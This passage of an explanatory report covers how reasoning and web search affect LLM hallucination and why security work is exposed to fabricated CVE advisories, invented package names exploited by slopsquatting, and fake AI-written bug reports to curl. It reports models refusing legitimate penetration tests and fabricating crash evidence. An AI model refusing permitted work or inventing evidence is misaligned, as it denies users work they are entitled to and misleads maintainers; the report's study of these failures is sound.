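| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7 | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8 | 1,454 | 1,073 |

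Nearly all of GPT-5.2's gain came between no reasoning and low effort. The percentage of Opus 4.5's claims that failed hardly changed, but the model made more claims at higher effort, so the number that failed rose from about 547 to 651.

The benefit of reasoning depends on the subject and the model. On medical questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated slightly more often with reasoning (74.0%) than without it (72.7%), and DeepSeek's reasoning version had about the same average rate as its ordinary one (76.8% compared with 75.8%). *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in artificial worlds where the testers know exactly what is true. On its hardest grid-world tasks, reasoning lowered the rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Sonnet 4.6. The older o3 had a lower rate than either, 15.5%.

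More recent models show the same small gains at high effort. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 got 77%, 78% and 79% right at its three highest effort settings, and its net score rose from 64 to 67. Its wrong answers stayed at about 12 or 13% of all questions. Extra reasoning helped far less on the image questions in Humanity's First Exam than on those with text or symbols, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong description.

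Reasoning can make a model more or less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less than the models they were based on. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning on, particularly about obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. One would expect this variation if abstention depends mainly on what developers reward during training.

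### What web search fixes and what it leaves

On average, search reduced errors in HalluHard more than reasoning did. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. Turning reasoning on had lowered GPT-5.2's average by only 5 points.

On short factual questions, search comes close to solving the problem. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, and about 3% of the questions in that test contain errors. Google's FACTS benchmark also suggests that search helps. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, when answering from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On questions where they could search, the scores were 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The two sets of questions are different, so the difference in a model's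 scores doesn't directly measure how much search helped, but the gap between the best and worst models was 46 points without search and 11 with it. Search seems to make up for much of what a model can't recall or won't try to answer from memory.

The improvement in long answers is less consistent. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, so search probably had little effect in either case. GPT-5.2 did better on legal questions with high reasoning effort and no search, at 25.7%.

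For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted missing or incorrect references separately. Subtracting these from the total leaves the claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them.

| Model | Reference missing or incorrect (%) | Real source, claim unsupported (%) | Claim supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
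| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from better references. Its share of claims that misrepresented a real source stayed at about 46–47%, while the share for Opus 4.5 fell by half.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kinds of sources the models found. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from their search results. They could find the right paper and cite it correctly after reading only a summary. Opus 4.5 cited many more encyclopedia-style pages, whose full text it could read. If this explanation is right, letting models read whole documents should remove many of the remaining errors.

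The errors that remain after a search are harder for users to catch. Anyone can spot an invented paper by looking up its title, but they have to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't support a claim.

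## Why is cybersecurity work exposed to fabricated facts?

Security work depends on exact strings, such as the number of a known flaw, the range of versions it affects, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the name of a software package. One wrong character can make a string useless or make it refer to something else. A language model can learn what these strings look like from thousands of examples, but it often has little chance to learn which string belongs to which flaw, file or package.

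File hashes are the extreme case. A hash is a fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 type always has 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, so any model can write a string that looks like one. But hash functions give unrelated results even for nearly identical files, so there is no pattern to learn. Each SHA-256 hash holds 256 bits, about as much as five of the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used to measure how much models can store, and it may appear in only one report.

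Many security facts are also newer than a model's training cutoff. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, expected that curl alone might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities that year, which would be a record.

### The number of a flaw

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system is a public catalogue of security flaws. Each entry has an identifier made of the letters CVE, a year and a number of at least four digits. For example, CVE-2016-3722 is a flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. In versions before 2.3, a user with several accounts could block logins by editing the "full name" field.

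A model that has read many entries can learn the format of the identifier and the usual wording of an advisory, with its product, severity and affected versions. But it can't infer from the number 3722 that the entry is about Jenkins. The catalogue has more than 300,000 entries, according to *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025), so identifying one takes about 18 bits (log₂ 300,000). Linking every number to its entry would take about 5.5 million bits, and a model with 7 billion parameters might store 14 billion, so it has enough room. Errors are more likely to come from training text mentioning most entries too rarely, and the singleton-rate bound predicts errors on such facts.

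In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real vulnerability identifiers and 100 fake ones with random numbers, and asked for the title, product, severity and description of each flaw. One evaluator judged that a reader might believe 96 of the advisories for real identifiers and 97 of those for fake ones.

ChatGPT's answers about real flaws were hardly better than its answers about fake ones. Of the 100 descriptions for real identifiers, 95 were totally different from the published advisory, and none was similar to it. When Abdullah and colleagues asked ChatGPT to check the fake identifiers, it flagged none of them. In requesting the advisories, they instructed the model to return only the labeled fields, which discouraged it from abstaining, and the version they tested is now old. The experiment is therefore better evidence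 of how the error arises than of how often current models make it.

ChatGPT did much better when given the text of real advisories, producing the correct identifier for 94 of 100. This may be because an advisory's product, versions and distinctive wording give the model far more to match than an identifier alone.

A model that looks up a flaw can still go wrong if the search returns the wrong record. The LEA study asked models about 500 flaws but paired each one with text about a different flaw. The models often treated the text as correct and based their analysis on it.

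### Package names that do not exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of reusable code in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it often includes a command to install a package, and sometimes no package of that name exists.

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, later presented at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then compared the names with lists of every package in the Python and JavaScript registries.

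Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% did not exist, with 205,474 distinct made-up names among them. The average share of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open ones, most of which had 1 to 34 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and 39% in none. Checking whether a model repeats its answer would therefore miss a large share of invented packages, though it exposes many invented birthdays.

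Models probably repeat invented package names more than invented birthdays because package names follow conventions that can lead a model to the same wrong name every time, whereas one birthday is as good a guess as another. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests causes including tutorials that call a package by an informal name and the habit of extending a naming scheme too far. For example, models try to install @ember/service as a separate package, although it is a module that comes only with the JavaScript framework Ember. Some models also mix up languages. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

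An invented package name is useful to an attacker when the model repeats it, because other users will probably never see a name that the model produces only once. If the name comes up whenever someone asks a similar question, an attacker can register it and upload malicious code, which the next person who follows the model's suggestion installs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It works because anyone can register an unused name and, as Churilov notes, neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

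### Newer models and real registrations

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He checked the package names they produced against the live registries in November 2026, counting a name as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

| Model | No usable code (%) | Invented names, share of package mentions (%) | Responses with an invented name, share of all (%) |
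|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per package mention but the lowest per response, because it declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. About 3.1% of its responses to the remaining prompts contained an invented name, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

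DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared at this level. The best rate is no better than GPT-4 Turbo's. However, the newer models may have been trained on the prompts, which were published in January 2025. The models also had no search tool, and developers have since released stronger ones. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

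All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 47 invented modules among the 403 that five newer models used, and concluded that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. The two results are compatible, because most invented names can be one-offs while a few common ones cause a large share of the risk. The second study was also much smaller, so names had fewer chances to recur.

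Attackers do not seem to register these names often. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for about six months. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. The comparison could have detected only a large effect of publishing the list. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers may have registered some of the names to protect them.

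Models also suggest names that once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. Churilov's data include at least 23 such names.

Other cases show that people and programs do install packages under invented names. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often recommended a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli, and he published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, as Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The security company Aikido describes another invented name, react-codeshift, which appeared in a set of instructions for coding agents. The name had spread through copying to 237 code repositories before an Aikido researcher registered it, and the package then received a couple of downloads a day. When an invented name has been copied that widely, a later model may learn it from its training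 data as it would a real one.

*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. A month later, criminals published almost 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages stole data and gave the criminals remote access to victims' computers. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links the packages' plausible names to AI hallucinations. But such names can also fool people searching by hand, so the names alone don't prove that a model recommended them. The malware in Churilov's data is the clearest confirmed case of an attacker using a name that a model had invented, but nobody has shown that the attacker got the name from a model.

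### Tests of security knowledge

Standard tests of security knowledge are a poor measure of fabrication. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists ten benchmarks for a model specialised in security, and at least six of them are multiple choice. A model guessing at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but it has almost no chance of guessing an identifier or a hash that it has to write out from memory. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether a model would invent an identifier when nobody supplies one.

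Tests closer to real work have found more problems. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their targets, which analysts usually extract from long written reports. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 such reports. The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length and were overconfident. They also gave inconsistent answers, which at least gives analysts a warning sign. Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt helped only partly.

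In *PentestEval* (2025), models often misread version ranges written in symbols, such as "< 2.3", but handled the same ranges correctly in plain words. This is a failure to read information already in the prompt, so it needs a different remedy from a missing fact. For example, an ordinary program can compare two version numbers without error. The models in the study also listed far more weaknesses than the tested systems had, and still missed some serious and well-documented ones.

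*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found the same combination of false alarms and missed flaws in eight models tested on five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities. Without access to the source code, the models found only 4–8% of the flaws. Their false positive rates ranged from 10% to 50%. The paper's specialised agents, which follow the methods of human testers, found more than half of the flaws in each family. Separating the model's reasoning from a fixed, rule-based classification step kept false positives below 20%.

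Some models also refused to carry out legitimate tests. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in two or three of five runs. Such refusals differ from abstention because the model declines when a task looks dangerous, not when it lacks an answer. Studies that count the two together can make a model look more careful about facts than it is.

### False reports to curl

People who find a flaw in open-source software usually report it to the maintainers, who must then check whether it is real. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) show a fabricated report about curl. It described a flaw in a function that did not exist and a crash that had not happened, with made-up debugger output and memory contents as evidence of the crash. Each part looked like real evidence, so only someone who checked it against the code could tell that it was false.

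In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop (worthless AI-written material). Only about 5% of submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. The curl security team had seven people, and several of them usually worked on each report for hours to days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

Until the end of January 2026, curl paid bounties for reports of real security flaws. Reporters lost nothing if a report was false, much as a model under binary grading loses nothing by guessing. In its notice about ending the payments, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

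In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that the fabricated reports had been practically gone since spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, and every one involved AI to some extent. Most were accurate, though far too long, and they often included a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem. By April, the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had already risen to about 15–16%.

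The end of the bounty may have driven away people who submitted guesses for money, but it probably doesn't explain the whole change. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend when Stenberg asked them. Better models and tools that run the code before reporting a flaw are a more likely common cause. When a model has to produce a working reproducer, running the code exposes any crash it made up.

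The same technology that produced the fake debugger session has also found many real flaws in curl, one of the most closely examined programs in the world. According to *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities serious enough to get a CVE number.

What the newer reports get wrong is mainly how much a bug matters. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

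| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Another 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference is because curl raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that human reporters also have trouble telling bugs from vulnerabilities. The distinction depends on how people use the software and what an attacker could realistically do, which can't be determined from the code alone.

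The completely wrong finding recommended replacing curl's correct method with a worse one, which would have introduced the vulnerability the finding warned about.

### What each check catches

The harm from a fabrication depends heavily on how cheaply someone can check it.

| Claim | Check | Typical effort | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| This package exists | Registry lookup | Seconds | A malicious or unrelated package with that name |
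| This CVE number is for this flaw | Query the database and read the entry | Minutes | Errors where the entry is incomplete |
| This hash is for this file | Recalculate it from the file | Seconds | Any hash, if nobody has the file |
| This input crashes the program | Run the reproducer | Hours to days, with assessment | A real bug wrongly described as a vulnerability |
| This group carried out the attack | Compare independent evidence | Weeks or longer | A mistaken attribution that fits the evidence |

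A registry lookup catches names that nobody has registered, but it fails in the case that matters most, when an attacker has already registered the name. It also passes real packages that do something other than what the user needs. In September 2026, Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as model inventions, and all four existed on PyPI (*Slopsquatting*, 2026). One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the user needs tabula-py.

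*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method that checks package names while the model generates them, but it has the same weakness, because a list of existing packages can't show which one the user needs. Aikido recommends checking a package's publisher as well as its name. A company can also allow only packages it has already approved, which blocks new malicious packages along with new useful ones.

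Other defences reduce the number of invented names before any check. Giving the models relevant package names from a search lowered the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5% in the August 2026 comparison of defences. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned one DeepSeek model on its valid answers, which cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7% but also lowered its score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%.

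A database query quickly exposes most fake CVE numbers. A user still has to read the entry, because a model can attach a real number to the wrong flaw. The entry may also lack details such as severity. NIST adds this information, but it acknowledged in April 2026 that it could not keep up with submissions, according to *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026). A very recent number may be missing from the database only because its details are not public yet, so a missing entry is weaker evidence of fabrication for a new number than for an old one.

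Running a reproducer shows whether a crash happens, so it catches invented reports well. It doesn't show whether an attacker could use the crash, and the maintainers now spend most of their time on that question. Stenberg notes that better reports take longer to assess. Maintainers can quickly dismiss an obviously false report, but they have to think carefully about a correct description of an unimportant bug.

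### False alarms and missed threats

A false alarm takes up the time of the people who check it. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them for 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. If one finding in nine is a real vulnerability, as in curl's list of 45, the review would cost about $320 per real vulnerability, or about $5,200 if each finding took a full working day to check.

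Even the higher figure can be justified for software with billions of installations, since a single serious flaw could do far more damage. For this reason, Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-assisted reports. But all five vulnerabilities on the list were low severity, and he has suggested that curl may leave the scanning program if later results are equally trivial.

The larger constraint is the number of qualified people. In his weekly message of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had been receiving about ten new reports a day. At four hours each, they would fill the working day of five people. From 26 October, curl therefore asked reporters to publish low- and medium-severity flaws openly, so that outsiders could help assess them. According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), more than 90% of submissions over the last few years were below high severity. Attackers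 can read the public reports too, so curl still handles the most serious ones in private.

Missed threats are harder to count because nobody reports them, and nothing looks wrong until an attacker finds the flaw. A model that overlooks more than 90% of the flaws in a test can still confidently report that an application is secure. A fabricated advisory can give the same false assurance if it leads an administrator to update the wrong product while the vulnerable one keeps running.

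How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a program will look up every CVE number and compare the entry with the claim, a wrong guess does little harm, so the model can answer with low confidence. It should be much surer before giving an install command that an agent will run without review, because a wrong command could run malicious code before anyone notices the mistake.

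Attribution probably needs the highest threshold. Attackers can copy each other's tools and leave misleading traces, and the evidence that would settle the question is often secret or missing. If a model names the wrong group, no database query will reveal the mistake, and an organisation may prepare for the wrong methods or accuse someone who was not involved.
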